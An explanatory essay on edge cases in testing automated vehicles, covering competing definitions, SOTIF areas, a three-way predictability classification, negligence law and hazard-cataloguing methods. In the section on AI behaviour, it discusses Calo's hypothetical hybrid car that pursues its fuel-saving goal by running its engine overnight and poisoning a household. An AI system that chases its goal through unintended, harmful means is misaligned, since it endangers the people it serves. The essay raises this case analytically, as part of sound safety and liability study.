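# Foreseeable, judgement-defying and nearly unpredictable edge cases in the testing of autonomous and AI systems

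## What an edge case is and how automated vehicles are tested

An edge case is a rare or unusual situation that a system may mishandle, often because its training data contain too few examples of it. The term comes up most often in the testing of self-driving vehicles, which can injure people on public roads. Developers try to find these situations before a vehicle carries passengers, but none finds them all.

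Phil Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) uses stop signs as a simple example, comparing two scenes. In the first, a pedestrian stands at an ordinary stop sign with a hand resting on the pole. The vehicle should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and drive on. In the second, a construction worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole. The vehicle should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow".

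A stop sign may be fixed in the ground with a person standing beside it, or a road worker may be holding it on a pole. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, and any good training set has many examples of each. A system may recognise all three perfectly without having learned that it matters whether the pole is fixed in the ground. If it treats the worker's sign as an ordinary stop sign, it will pause and then drive into the roadworks.

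Other clues could help, though each can fail. The worker probably wears high-visibility clothing. The construction zone may be visible or round a corner. A detailed map could record the permanent signs, but maps contain errors, and some vehicles have no map for some locations. School traffic adds complications. A crossing guard's paddle means stop only when the guard extends it, and a pupil may wear a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it.

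### The driving system and its limits

An automated driving system, or ADS, is the part of the vehicle that does the driving. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, defines an ADS as hardware and software that can together perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis within a specific operational design domain. The driving task covers what a driver does from moment to moment, such as steering, braking, watching the road, choosing a lane and signalling, but not planning the trip. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) applies the term ADS to Levels 3 to 5 of the industry's automation scale, which runs from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car can steer and brake, but a person must watch the road throughout.

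The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions a developer has designed a system to work in, including the weather, places, times of day and kinds of road. An ADS designed for dry daytime streets in one city has a small ODD that excludes snow. Narrowing the ODD removes many edge cases, but only if the vehicle can detect when it has reached the ODD's limits. Roadworks, for example, can appear overnight on a street that the developer chose because it had none.

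To test a system inside its ODD, engineers write scenarios, which describe sequences of road events with adjustable values such as speeds and distances. For instance, a car ahead brakes sharply, with a gap of 20 metres in the first run and 15 in the next. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) sets out one way to produce scenarios in bulk. It pairs each of 21 driving behaviours with the conditions in the ODD, and each pairing yields a family of tests with its own pass and fail criteria.

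Because an ADS relies on machine learning, its developers also worry about out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the model's training data. Koopman gives the example of a developer who has collected road data on dry days and wet days. A damp road after rain lies between the two groups, and the model may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen or flooded road lies far from both, and the model has no basis for responding to it. In either case, the usual remedy is to collect more data.

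Oil or sand on a dry road poses a harder problem, because the dry-day data should represent such conditions but they are too rare to have turned up in it. Koopman compares this to a lottery. A record of a million tickets will probably contain no grand prize, although grand prizes exist and are the reason people play. Severe crashes are similarly rare per mile. Many kinds of road event are each rare, but together they add up to a risk too large to ignore.

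### Three definitions of an edge case

Researchers have not agreed on one definition of an edge case. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, attributes this partly to the lack of a fixed threshold for "rare", since what counts as rare varies with the vehicle, its ODD, the regulations and the developer's safety goals.

The survey describes one usage in which an edge case has a single parameter at an extreme value, such as very low visibility, while a "corner case" combines several conditions that are each normal, such as moderate rain, a bend, dense traffic and sudden braking. The worker's stop sign is a corner case in this sense. However, many authors use the two terms interchangeably, and "edge case" can serve for both. An anomaly differs from both because it need not cause the vehicle any difficulty, as with a strange object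 in a distant field.

The most familiar definition of an edge case is based on how rarely a situation occurs in the world. The European Commission associates edge cases with unexpected conditions that have "an exceptionally low probability of occurrence". Rahmani and colleagues call a situation an edge case if it is novel or rare, needs specific design attention, and will still occur often enough in a full-scale fleet to be a problem. They include novelty to cover things like e-scooters, which were once new to the streets but did not stay rare. Researchers can get the frequencies from traffic records without considering any particular vehicle, but for the same reason this definition does not help them predict which situations a particular vehicle will get wrong.

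A second definition depends on what the system can predict. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) defines a corner case as a situation with a relevant object in a relevant location that a modern autonomous driving system cannot predict. This excludes events that are hard to predict but irrelevant to driving, such as an aircraft suddenly entering the camera's view or a pedestrian behaving erratically far away. It also excludes unusual situations that the system can predict, because Bolte, Bär and colleagues assume that the system will then act appropriately.

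Their proposed detector turns this into a calculation. A model takes the preceding video frames, $x_{t-n}$ to $x_{t-1}$, and predicts the current one, $\hat{x}_t$. Subtracting the real frame gives the prediction error:

$$e_t = \hat{x}_t - x_t$$

A second network labels every pixel as one of 19 classes, of which eight (people, riders and kinds of vehicle) count as relevant. The detector then checks whether large errors fall on a relevant object that may cross the vehicle's path, and gives each frame a score between 0 and 1. The method could run in the car to give warnings, or search recorded video for scenes worth adding to the training data.

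Koopman defines an edge case as anything that the training data under-represent or lack, however common it is on the street. Examples include heavy parkas in summer and ice cream trucks in winter.

These definitions can classify the same scene differently. Suppose a developer keeps its cars away from construction zones while it gathers data, so that the training set contains almost nobody in high-visibility clothing. The cars later meet a road worker standing still beside the lane. The worker is not an edge case if the term means something rare in the world, because road workers are a common sight. Nor is the worker an edge case by Bolte and colleagues' definition, at least as their detector applies it, because a motionless figure looks much the same from one frame to the next. By Koopman's definition, however, the worker is an edge case. Koopman's team found a similar problem in an early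 perception system, which had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because it had not been trained in rain or in construction zones. A pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars can be an edge case by Bolte and colleagues' definition but not by Koopman's, because such events may be plentiful in the training data even though the preceding frames give no sign of them.

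Koopman's version is the most useful of the three for developers, because it focuses on something they control and they can't use it to excuse an embarrassing incident as "rare". But Koopman goes too far in concluding that any mistake by a vehicle without an equipment defect is an edge case by definition. A car with a wrong rule about right of way will fail in situations it has met thousands of times. Koopman also acknowledges that retraining sometimes does not fix a fault, which suggests that a shortage of examples is not always the whole cause.

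None of the three definitions determines whether a competent team could have identified the situation before it happened. A test team needs to know this above all, and it is the starting point for dividing edge cases into foreseeable, judgement-defying and nearly unpredictable ones.

### Simulation, closed track and public road

Testing happens in three places. In simulation, a computer model replaces one or more physical elements, which may be the traffic, the sensors or the entire vehicle. Siemens, which sells engineering software, says virtual tests can be used to build statistical confidence in a system and to find difficult scenarios for physical testing. A simulator can repeat the scene of the worker with the stop sign thousands of times without injuring anyone, changing the light, the angle of the sign and the worker's clothing.

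A simulation may not reproduce real conditions accurately. If it models the effect of glare on a camera badly, passing a test in simulated glare is weak evidence that the vehicle can handle real glare. Rahmani and colleagues list this gap between simulation and reality among the field's main challenges. Developers therefore have to keep checking their simulators against real driving. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, describes doing this with a continuous feed of real-world data and parallel physical tests.

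Closed-track tests use real tyres, sensors and weather while keeping the public away. *Closed Track Testing To Assess Prototype Level-3 Autonomous Vehicle Readiness* describes how a team in Ohio prepared a prototype for rural roads. The team used soft targets and robotic platforms in place of other road users at a proving ground, mainly to learn the prototype's limitations well enough to identify a safe ODD for it. Developers can also use track tests to show that a safety driver is able to take over. AustriaTech's *Code of Practice* requires tests on private ground to demonstrate at least this before a vehicle goes onto Austrian public roads.

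Track tests lack variety. Each run takes staff and time, a foam pedestrian does not hesitate or wave the car on, and someone has to arrange everything that happens.

Public roads supply unarranged events in roughly the proportions that the finished vehicle will meet. Driving on them can also measure macroscopic risk, the average risk that a system poses to society, such as its rate of fatal accidents. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, distinguish this from microscopic risk, the risk in one scene or scenario, which scenario tests address. Engineers have traditionally measured macroscopic risk by driving long distances, but for highly automated vehicles the necessary distance becomes impractical. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the known ways of reducing that distance and found that every one had a gap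 or some other substantial shortcoming, and that no alternative could fully replace road testing. Road tests also expose bystanders to an unfinished system, and testers cannot produce rare events on demand.

Developers therefore use the three together. Chris Urmson, chief executive of the self-driving company Aurora, described the usual loop in a discussion reported in Reason Foundation's *The Critical Role of On-Road Testing for Automated Vehicle Development*. Sensors on human-driven cars record real traffic. Engineers run the recordings through simulators repeatedly to amplify the tricky moments, then validate the revised software on public roads.

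A proposed United Nations technical regulation on ADS requires the same combination of virtual, track and real-world testing, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). UN News (2026) reports the adoption in June of global ADS rules, under which manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. A companion text, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

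### The four areas of SOTIF

A car can cause harm even when every component works as intended, as when the ADS drives past the worker's sign. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such hazards. It defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, meaning gaps in what the designers specified or in how well the system performs. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse by the people in the car, but not cyberattacks or component faults. Component faults fall under ISO 26262.

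The standard divides all scenarios by whether the developer knows of them and whether they are hazardous for the current system.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2 | Area 3 |

The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3. Engineers work on area 2 by looking for triggering conditions, which ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes as specific conditions of a driving scenario that start a system reaction and may lead to a hazardous event. In the stop-sign case, the triggering condition is a person controlling traffic with a loose sign, and the insufficiency is that the system cannot tell such a sign from a fixed one. The scenario is in area 3 until someone at the company thinks of it and writes it down, which moves it to area 2. The company can then improve the system, restrict its use (for example,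 by keeping it away from roadworks) or arrange for a person to take over. If tests show that the fix works, the scenario moves to area 1. After any change to the system, the team returns to the specification and repeats the analysis, because a fix for one scenario may create a hazard in another.

The team can track its progress on area 2 by ticking items off a list, but it has no such list for area 3. The standard still requires evidence that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios, the risk that remains after all testing and fixes, meets the acceptance criteria set earlier. According to Betschinske and colleagues' summary, the recommended methods for this include exploring real-world scenarios and running test fleets over long periods.

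Simulation can also move scenarios out of area 3. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), software generates layouts for a simulated autonomous system to navigate. When a layout makes the system violate a safety boundary, the framework flags it as area 3, and engineers then treat it as a known hazard and look for a mitigation. But the layouts express triggering conditions that people had already named, such as occlusion, clutter and narrow passages, so only the particular arrangement was new to the engineers. Similarly, a team may have "worker directs traffic by hand" on its list and still not know that its car fails at dusk when the worker's sign is half turned. A search that starts from known types will find many such variants, but it is much less likely to reach a scenario that belongs to no type on the list.

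## Sorting an edge case by how predictable it is

A test team can sort an edge case by asking two questions about it.

1. Could a competent team have named this type of case before deployment?
2. If so, could it have stated the right action in terms that the law and careful drivers accept?

An edge case is foreseeable if the team could have named its type and people can agree on the right action beforehand. It is judgement-defying if the team could have named the type but people dispute the right action, or nobody can specify it beforehand. It is nearly unpredictable if a competent team would probably not have named even its type. The label includes "nearly" because someone has probably imagined almost any event.

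This working classification is not part of any standard, but it is useful because each category calls for different work. For a foreseeable case, the team can write a test with a pass criterion, a rule for deciding whether the system's behaviour was acceptable. For a judgement-defying case, the team must first deal with the dispute over what counts as passing. It cannot write a specific test for a nearly unpredictable case, so it has to prepare the system for surprises in general.

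The questions are about a competent team, which may differ from the team that built the vehicle. Some manufacturers run their own simulations of an event, record the range of speeds, positions and other values, and define whatever falls inside that range as foreseeable. Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, object that this lets a manufacturer use a gap in its simulations as an excuse. If no simulation included a child running after a ball, the child counts as unforeseeable, although all drivers should expect one on a residential street. A competent team would also have looked at crash reports, local records and published lists of hazards.

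### How the categories fit the SOTIF areas

A foreseeable case that the vehicle mishandles belongs in SOTIF area 2, known and hazardous, once the team has written it down. A nearly unpredictable case that the vehicle would mishandle starts in area 3, unknown and hazardous. Area 3 also contains the foreseeable cases that the developer missed. If a team forgets about school buses, a bus with its stop sign out is in area 3 for that team, even though the case is foreseeable. Czarnecki (2026), in *Systematizing the Unusual*, a paper on identifying road hazards, points out that the standard gives some example hazards but no systematic method for discovering them, so how much a team knows depends heavily on how thoroughly it has searched for hazards.

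Judgement-defying cases have no area of their own. The developer knows of them, which rules out areas 3 and 4. Choosing between areas 1 and 2 depends on whether the vehicle's behaviour is acceptable, and people disagree about that, so two competent teams could put the same behaviour in different areas.

A software fix that moves a scenario from area 2 to area 1 does not change its category, because the scenario was just as easy to name before the fix.

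### Six cases sorted

| Case | Could a competent team have named the type? | Could it have stated the right action? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A school bus stops with its stop sign out | Yes | Yes: stop and stay stopped | Foreseeable |
| A child chases a ball into a quiet street | Yes | Yes: slow down or stop when the ball appears | Foreseeable |
| A child chases a ball onto a busy highway | Yes | Disputed | Judgement-defying |
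| A stopped truck blocks a narrow one-way street | Yes | Disputed | Judgement-defying |
| An aircraft makes an emergency landing on a highway | Experts disagree | Broadly: keep clear | Foreseeable or nearly unpredictable |
| A robotaxi drags a pedestrian whom another car has struck | Doubtful before 2023, yes since | Yes: do not move off | Nearly unpredictable, then foreseeable |

School buses are easy to sort as foreseeable, because a competent team could have named them in advance, even though people disagree about whether they are edge cases. Tech Brew (2026) cites the trouble Waymo's robotaxis have had with school buses as an example of a situation too common to count as an edge case. By Koopman's definition, it can still be one if the training data contain too few school buses.

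The category of the child-with-the-ball case depends on the road. On a quiet street, slowing down delays the vehicle only a little. On a busy highway, hard braking may cause the car behind to run into it, and Kraus and colleagues leave open what a reasonable vehicle should do. The blocked-street example comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has one-way streets so tightly lined with parked cars that nothing can pass a stopped truck. A vehicle stuck behind one could wait, sound its horn or reverse out against the one-way rule. A careful driver might do any of these, depending on how long the truck seems likely to stay.

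Specialists differ on how to treat a plane landing on a highway. Kraus and colleagues use it as their example of an event that an expert should reject as unreasonable when compiling test scenarios, but Czarnecki's hazard catalogue includes it. Koopman describes a related case, a stop sign at which drivers give way to crossing jet fighters, and has seen such crossings at naval air stations. A developer whose vehicles will drive on those bases could learn about the crossings by asking people who work there.

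### Manhole explosions

On 17 November 2014, an underground explosion in Midtown Manhattan threw four manhole covers into the air. One crashed through the windscreen of Osman Bah's taxi and permanently injured him. A test team in a city with newer wiring might call this a freak accident.

A manhole explosion would not surprise New York's firefighters. According to THE CITY's *It's Manhole Explosion Season* (2020), the city's fire department logged nearly 4,000 dispatches for manhole explosions between 2009 and 2018, among more than 45,000 manhole emergencies. In January and February, it responded to about three explosions a day. The explosions injured at least 57 people over the decade. The most common cause is old electrical wiring coming into contact with rain or melted snow and road salt.

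A spokesperson for Con Edison, the city's largest electricity supplier, said the number of explosions in its system was "not even close" to the fire department's figure, and neither organisation explained the difference. But even a tenth of the department's figure would be about 400 explosions in ten years, which is ample reason for a team planning to operate in New York to put them on its list.

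The right response is also fairly clear. Czarnecki notes that smoke sometimes comes out of a manhole cover's vents for minutes before an explosion, and recommends that a vehicle detect the smoke, slow down and keep away. Manhole explosions are therefore a foreseeable case in New York. A team elsewhere could have identified this type of case without local records, as Czarnecki did by pairing the word "exploding" with "manhole" from a list of things found on roads.

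### Rare events that people take for impossible

People often call a disaster of this kind a "black swan", a rare event that takes everyone by surprise and has very serious consequences. The usual explanation is that the world changed in a way nobody could predict, but *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park et al., 2024) argues that some black swans occur in an unchanging world because people misjudge how likely an event is and how bad it would be.

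They state this in terms of a situation $s$ and an action $a$. Let $P(s,a)$ be the real probability that the two occur together and $R(s,a)$ the real value of the result, which is negative for a crash. The symbol † marks what people believe. A black swan of this kind satisfies both conditions:

$$P^{\dagger}(s,a) = 0 < P(s,a), \qquad R^{\dagger}(s,a) > R(s,a)$$

People believe the event is impossible although it has a small chance of happening, and they overestimate how good its result would be. Lee and colleagues prove that distorted probabilities alone can change which plan looks best, even in a problem with only three possible situations and two steps. They also find that longer experience does not necessarily correct the error, because people's estimates converge on their own distorted picture of the world. This suggests that more test driving may not help if the people reviewing the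 recordings dismiss a smoking manhole as irrelevant.

Lee and colleagues' main example is the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which they say went bankrupt within 72 hours while nothing changed except investors' perception. This example is weak because investors' confidence helps keep a bank solvent. The line between a changing and an unchanging world also depends on the period chosen. Lee and colleagues show that any black swan counts as coming from an unchanging world if the period is short enough.

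Manhole explosions fit the hypothesis better. New York newspapers were reporting manhole fires in 1915, and THE CITY found that the number of manhole incidents had stayed fairly consistent since 2005. A team that assigns a manhole explosion a probability of zero has missed a foreseeable case, even if the team is surprised when one happens.

### How finely to describe a case

The answer to the naming question also depends on how the event is worded. The fire department's ten-year figure averages about 400 manhole explosions a year. For the narrower category of explosions that dislodge the cover, THE CITY's *NYC Manhole Fires Have Doubled in the Last Two Years* (2022) reports 134 in the 2020 fiscal year and 281 in the next. An explosion that launches four covers, one of them into a taxi, may have happened only once. At the other extreme, "an object hits the vehicle" is easy to foresee but so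 broad that it is almost useless to engineers.

A workable rule is to describe each edge case as broadly as possible, provided that the same response is right for everything the description covers. A smoking manhole, an airborne cover and an open hole in the road need separate entries, because the vehicle should keep its distance from the first, track the second and avoid driving over the third. Bah's accident does not need its own entry, because the number of covers makes no difference to what a driver should do. Czarnecki also had to weigh specialised categories against general ones while building the catalogue, and concluded that the exact divisions matter less than covering all the reasonably foreseeable hazards.

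Teams can also miss a case by describing one vehicle at a time. A single robotaxi reaching a traffic light that has lost power is an obvious case to test. But Koopman points out that a power cut may confuse many robotaxis at once, and that all of them may then need help from the company's remote staff. Testing a single car would not reveal that the company has too few staff to respond.

### Reasonable foreseeability in negligence law

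Courts have long had to decide how specifically to describe an accident. Under the law of negligence, an injured person can claim damages from someone who failed to take reasonable care. In the classic British statement of this duty, people must take reasonable care to avoid acts that they can reasonably foresee are likely to injure their neighbour.

*Hughes v Lord Advocate*, decided by the House of Lords in 1963, concerned a manhole explosion. In Edinburgh in 1958, Post Office workmen went for tea and left a manhole open under a tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and some of the paraffin turned to vapour and exploded, burning him severely. Experts agreed that nobody would have expected the explosion, and the Scottish courts rejected the claim for that reason.

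The House of Lords reversed the decision. A child playing with a lamp might well burn himself, so this kind of harm was foreseeable, and the strange way it happened was no defence. One judge called the distinction between burning and explosion "too fine to warrant acceptance". The rule about responses leads to the same result, because leaving someone to guard the manhole would have prevented both an ordinary burn and the explosion.

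Courts limit how broadly they will describe a harm. The law professor Ryan Calo, writing in Communications of the ACM in 2018, cites a 1954 decision by a Washington court. A demolition company is liable if its explosives shake a nearby garage until it collapses, but not if the vibrations cause the mink on a nearby farm to eat their young, because the company could not have foreseen that category of harm.

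*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) describes three points in a US negligence case where foreseeability can matter. A judge decides whether the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care, and most state courts consider foreseeability here, although Arizona, Wisconsin and a few others do not. A jury then decides whether the defendant breached the duty, given how likely and severe the foreseeable harm was and what precautions were available. The jury also decides on "proximate cause", which requires the injury to be of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk. Injured people tend to describe the risk in general terms, while defendants emphasise the particular chain of events.

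Kraus and colleagues propose calculating foreseeability with the Hand formula, a standard legal test of whether a precaution was worth taking. On their reading, a harm is reasonably foreseeable if the burden of preventing it, $B$, is less than its probability, $P$, multiplied by the loss, $L$:

$$B < P \times L$$

They work through the example of the child and the ball with illustrative figures. On the quiet street, stopping abruptly raises the vehicle's costs from 9,000 to 37,000, so the burden is 28,000. The expected loss combines a 60% chance of a fatal injury, a 25% chance of a serious one and a 15% chance of no accident, and comes to 1,162,965. The burden is far smaller than the expected loss, so the accident counts as foreseeable. On the highway, the burden rises to 1,878,000, mostly because the car behind may hit the vehicle and injure or kill its passengers. This exceeds the expected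 loss of 868,190, so the accident counts as unforeseeable.

The second result is misleading, because anyone can imagine a child running onto a highway. The formula gives "unforeseeable" because the precaution is too burdensome. That is a judgement about what the vehicle should do, and it has little to do with whether anyone could have predicted the event. "Judgement-defying" describes the case better and keeps it on the team's list.

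### When the AI's own behaviour is the surprise

Some legal scholars argue that AI makes this approach harder to apply. A trained model can find patterns that no person would notice and act on them in ways its developers did not plan. Abungu reports that the legal scholar Yavar Bathaee asks how a reasonable person could be expected to foresee a system's behaviour when its own builders cannot.

Calo imagines a hybrid car whose designers give it the goal of saving fuel and let it experiment. The car learns that it is more efficient when it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its petrol engine overnight in the garage and kills the household with carbon monoxide. The designers had foreseen crashes and empty tanks, but not poisoning. Courts require the category of harm to be foreseeable even under strict liability, which needs no proof of carelessness. Calo therefore thinks this would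 be a hard case, and that courts may have to rethink the requirement.

The example is less difficult if it is described the way the House of Lords described the lamp. An engine running in a closed garage is a well-known danger, and only the trigger for starting it was new. A team that asked what would happen if the engine started unattended could have identified the hazard without guessing the trigger.

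Abungu replies to Bathaee and others that unpredictability results from developers' choices. Developers adopt complex models because they perform better than simpler ones that people can interpret, and they deliberately leave decisions to the model. On this view, a property they chose to accept should not excuse them from liability. When AI agents that work with little or no human oversight injure people, Abungu wants courts to treat the broad risks of malfunction, misuse and misalignment (system behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) as foreseeable at the duty stage. Developers could still argue before a jury that the particular injury was unforeseeable.

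The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object that people cannot take precautions against something they cannot anticipate, so liability for it will not make them more careful. Abungu answers that liability would still help injured people get a remedy, and might push developers towards more transparent models. This answer is more convincing about compensation than about testing. Decision trees, a transparent alternative Abungu mentions, cannot interpret a city street well enough to drive through it, and a test team cannot work out what to test from a heading as broad as "malfunction".

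### Hindsight, excuses and shifting categories

Knowing the outcome of an accident makes it look more predictable than it was. Abungu notes that US courts try to avoid this bias by considering what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. People reviewing a robotaxi incident can do the same by accepting only evidence that existed before deployment, such as an earlier incident or an entry in a public record. Reviewers may still disagree about evidence that existed but had to be requested. THE CITY obtained the fire department's figures through a freedom of information request, so a developer in 2014 would have had to ask for them. A team can avoid some of these disagreements by saving, before the vehicles go into service, a dated list of the types of edge case it has considered.

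Companies may also use the classification as an excuse. Koopman complains that public relations staff already hide behind the term "edge case", and "nearly unpredictable" would be a stronger excuse. A company that uses the label should therefore have to show where it looked for hazards and what it found, preferably to outside reviewers. Even when the label is accurate, it explains only why there was no specific test and does not excuse a vehicle that had no safe way to respond to something unfamiliar.

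Cases also change category as incidents accumulate. Before 2023, a competent team might not have listed a pedestrian being hit by another car and then trapped under the team's own vehicle, but since the Cruise crash every team should. A disputed case can become foreseeable when a legislature or court settles the right action. Language models are also making cases easier to name. Czarnecki used GPT-4 and GPT-5 to suggest hazards, and a team with better models could be expected to name more.

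Predictability depends on location as well as time. Czarnecki notes that riding on the roofs of cars and vans may be relatively common in parts of South-East Asia and Africa but is an edge case in North America and Europe. Each classification therefore needs a date and a place, and a team has to reclassify its cases when it enters a new city or when another company's vehicle fails in a new way. Most cases that change category become foreseeable, so the list of cases a developer must test keeps growing.

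## Listing and testing the foreseeable cases

Testing foreseeable cases starts with a list of hazards, because a team can test a case only after someone has written it down. The team then turns each hazard into scenarios, decides what counts as passing, and measures how much its tests cover.

Rahmani and colleagues divide methods for finding edge cases into data-driven and knowledge-driven ones. Data-driven methods search recordings and crash data for unusual events. Knowledge-driven methods start from what experts know about roads and can identify events that no dataset contains. Czarnecki built the hazard catalogue using GOBI (guideword- and ontology-based hazard identification), which combines the two approaches.

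### Building a list with guidewords

GOBI begins with an ontology, a structured catalogue of the things a vehicle might meet. It covers roads and signs, vehicles, pedestrians, animals, objects that do not belong on a road, weather and light, nearby buildings and power lines, and social events such as festivals and protests. Czarnecki started from an existing ontology, WISE Drive, and extended it as the work went on.

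The next step is to pair the entries with guidewords, which describe ways for something to be broken, dangerous or out of the ordinary. This produces hazards such as "malfunctioning traffic lights" and "unsecured cargo". It resembles HAZOP, an older method in which engineers apply words such as "more", "less" and "late" to the parameters of an industrial process. GOBI applies a wider set of words to the world outside the vehicle. Czarnecki's list has about a hundred guidewords, including "fishtailing", "pranking" and "out of context".

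Pairing 100 guidewords with 200 road elements would give 20,000 combinations, most of them useless, such as "fatigued lane marking". Experts discard the implausible ones, and a language model can help them sort the pairs.

For each hazard that remains, the analyst records its causes, its effects, how likely it is in a given place, and how a driver and an automated vehicle should respond. The proper response matters most for testing because the team can turn it into a pass criterion.

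The analyst then looks for public video of the hazard from dashcams, doorbells, drones and phones, and checks against news reports that the footage is genuine. Annotators mark what happens and when. One dashcam video from Burlington, Ontario, shows a truck's tyre bursting on a motorway in May 2020. The annotators marked 11 hazardous conditions in less than four seconds of footage, including a dust cloud, a separated vehicle part and a truck veering into oncoming traffic. A search for one hazard often turns up others, which the analyst adds to the ontology and the list. Czarnecki found that vision-language models could suggest labels for the videos but often misidentified objects or missed important cues, so people still had to check the annotations.

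The catalogue now contains 347 hazardous conditions, illustrated by 893 videos and 344 images, mostly from the United States and Canada. Only about a hundred came from the initial top-down pass, in which Czarnecki applied guidewords to the ontology. People identified the other 70% or so while searching for and studying recordings.

This is a good reason not to stop after a brainstorming session, although the top-down pass was a first attempt, and a longer one with guidewords might have found more than a third of the road hazards. Many entries, such as a car driving off with the fuel hose still in its tank, look obvious once someone has written them down.

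The catalogue has several limits, most of which Czarnecki acknowledges:

- It is incomplete, and someone has to keep extending it.
- The number of videos of a hazard does not show how common it is. People like to post videos of "car surfing", but hardly anyone has filmed an earthquake while crossing a bridge.
- A single camera shows only part of a scene.
- Most of the recordings show human drivers, so hazards that only automated vehicles create are probably under-represented.
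- Ranking the hazards by risk is difficult, because frequencies are often unknown and the severity of something like "lost cargo" depends on the details.

The catalogue also does not settle which hazards a vehicle must handle. Czarnecki suggests borrowing the "reasonable person" standard from law. Under this standard, if a hazard is reasonably foreseeable and a skilful, alert and sober driver could handle it, an automated vehicle should handle it at least as safely.

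### Other sources of hazards

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method associated with the engineer Nancy Leveson, starts with the system rather than situations on the road. Analysts diagram what controls what, then ask how each command could be unsafe. A command may be missing when needed, present when it should not be, badly timed, or too short or too long. In the case of the road worker with the stop sign, this analysis shows that the vehicle could fail by never braking, or by braking correctly and then releasing the brakes while the sign still shows "stop".

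GOBI would put the worker on the list, and STPA would show what the vehicle could do wrong when it meets them. Czarnecki recommends using them in that order. STPA also applies to people. Waymo used it to design the procedures for its track tests, which led to a rule that a second coordinator must review each test plan.

Crash records have the advantage of describing real events. In *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles*, Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel (2024) classified crash causes using 588 reports of crashes involving automated vehicles, then checked the classification against another 117 reports from California. The early sample clustered around a few causes, so they had to add news stories, well-known accidents and their own experiences to find rarer ones. Crash records also leave out near misses.

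The British project D-RISK tried to fill that gap by asking the public for their own stories, which it combined with traffic-camera footage and accident reports. Its partners included the simulation companies dRISK.ai and Claytex, Imperial College London, and DG Cities, which ran the public research. According to DG Cities' *Introducing Project D-RISK*, the project wanted stories that begin "you'll never believe what I once saw" rather than everyday incidents.

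D-RISK's online survey asked people to describe a situation, what they and others did, and how it ended. The 1,034 usable responses supplied 411 edge cases. Almost a third were near misses of the kind that accident reports do not capture. Such memories are poor evidence of speeds and distances, but a team needs only the type of event for its list and can get those figures elsewhere.

D-RISK also reported that vehicles trained on its programme reacted six times more quickly to high-risk situations. Traffic Technology Today described the gain as a six-fold improvement in detecting the risk of a collision, which is a different measure. In either case, improvement on the kinds of situation in a library is weak evidence of improvement on other kinds.

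### From a hazard to a scenario

An entry such as "cutting in" is too vague to run as a test. Engineers usually make it specific in three stages, which the German research project PEGASUS introduced. ISO 34502 (2022), a standard for evaluating the safety of automated driving with scenarios, later adopted them.

A functional scenario describes the event in words, such as "a slower car in the next lane moves in front of the automated car". A logical scenario gives a range for each parameter, such as a gap of 5 to 40 metres. A concrete scenario fixes every value so that anyone can repeat the test. For example, the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h, the other car at 30 km/h, and the gap is 20 metres.

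Waymo has long worked in roughly this way. Its *How do we prepare for rare and odd situations on the road?* (2015) described a team that thought up strange events and staged them on a test track. In one, a person came out of a roadside portable toilet, sometimes slowly and sometimes with a leap. Engineers then varied the person's height and direction in simulation to produce hundreds or thousands of versions of the event.

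The ranges should come from evidence, because a range that is too narrow will leave out events that occur. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo takes speeds and accelerations from crash databases, its own recordings and naturalistic driving studies, which record ordinary people driving their own cars. Police reports are not enough, because they contain little information about how the vehicles were moving before a crash.

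A new city can require new scenarios as well as new values. Waymo drew a set of core scenarios from its service in the suburbs around Chandler, Arizona. Before starting driverless rides in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, it compared the streets there with those around Chandler. Pedestrians were eight to nine times as common on the new streets. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians in a ten-second window were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in Chandler.

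People on scooters and skateboards passed close and fast 17 times as often in the new areas. The existing tests covered riders who stayed on the road or in a crosswalk, but too few covered riders who started in a crosswalk and suddenly left it. Waymo added that scenario and parked a pickup truck near the corner to hide the rider. It also added pedestrians who break away from a crowd, and one who jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

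### Choosing which values to run

Each extra parameter multiplies the number of possible tests. Suppose a cut-in has ten factors: the two cars' speeds, the gap, how fast the other car moves sideways, its size, the light, the rain, the road surface, the curve of the road, and the traffic behind. If the team picks four values for each, the number of combinations is:

$$4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

At one minute per run, a single simulator would take about two years to test this hazard alone. Engineers call this problem "parameter explosion".

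Pairwise testing is a common way round it. Instead of running every combination, the team makes sure that every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of each other factor. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair of factors has 16 combinations of values:

$$\binom{10}{2} \times 4^2 = 45 \times 16 = 720$$

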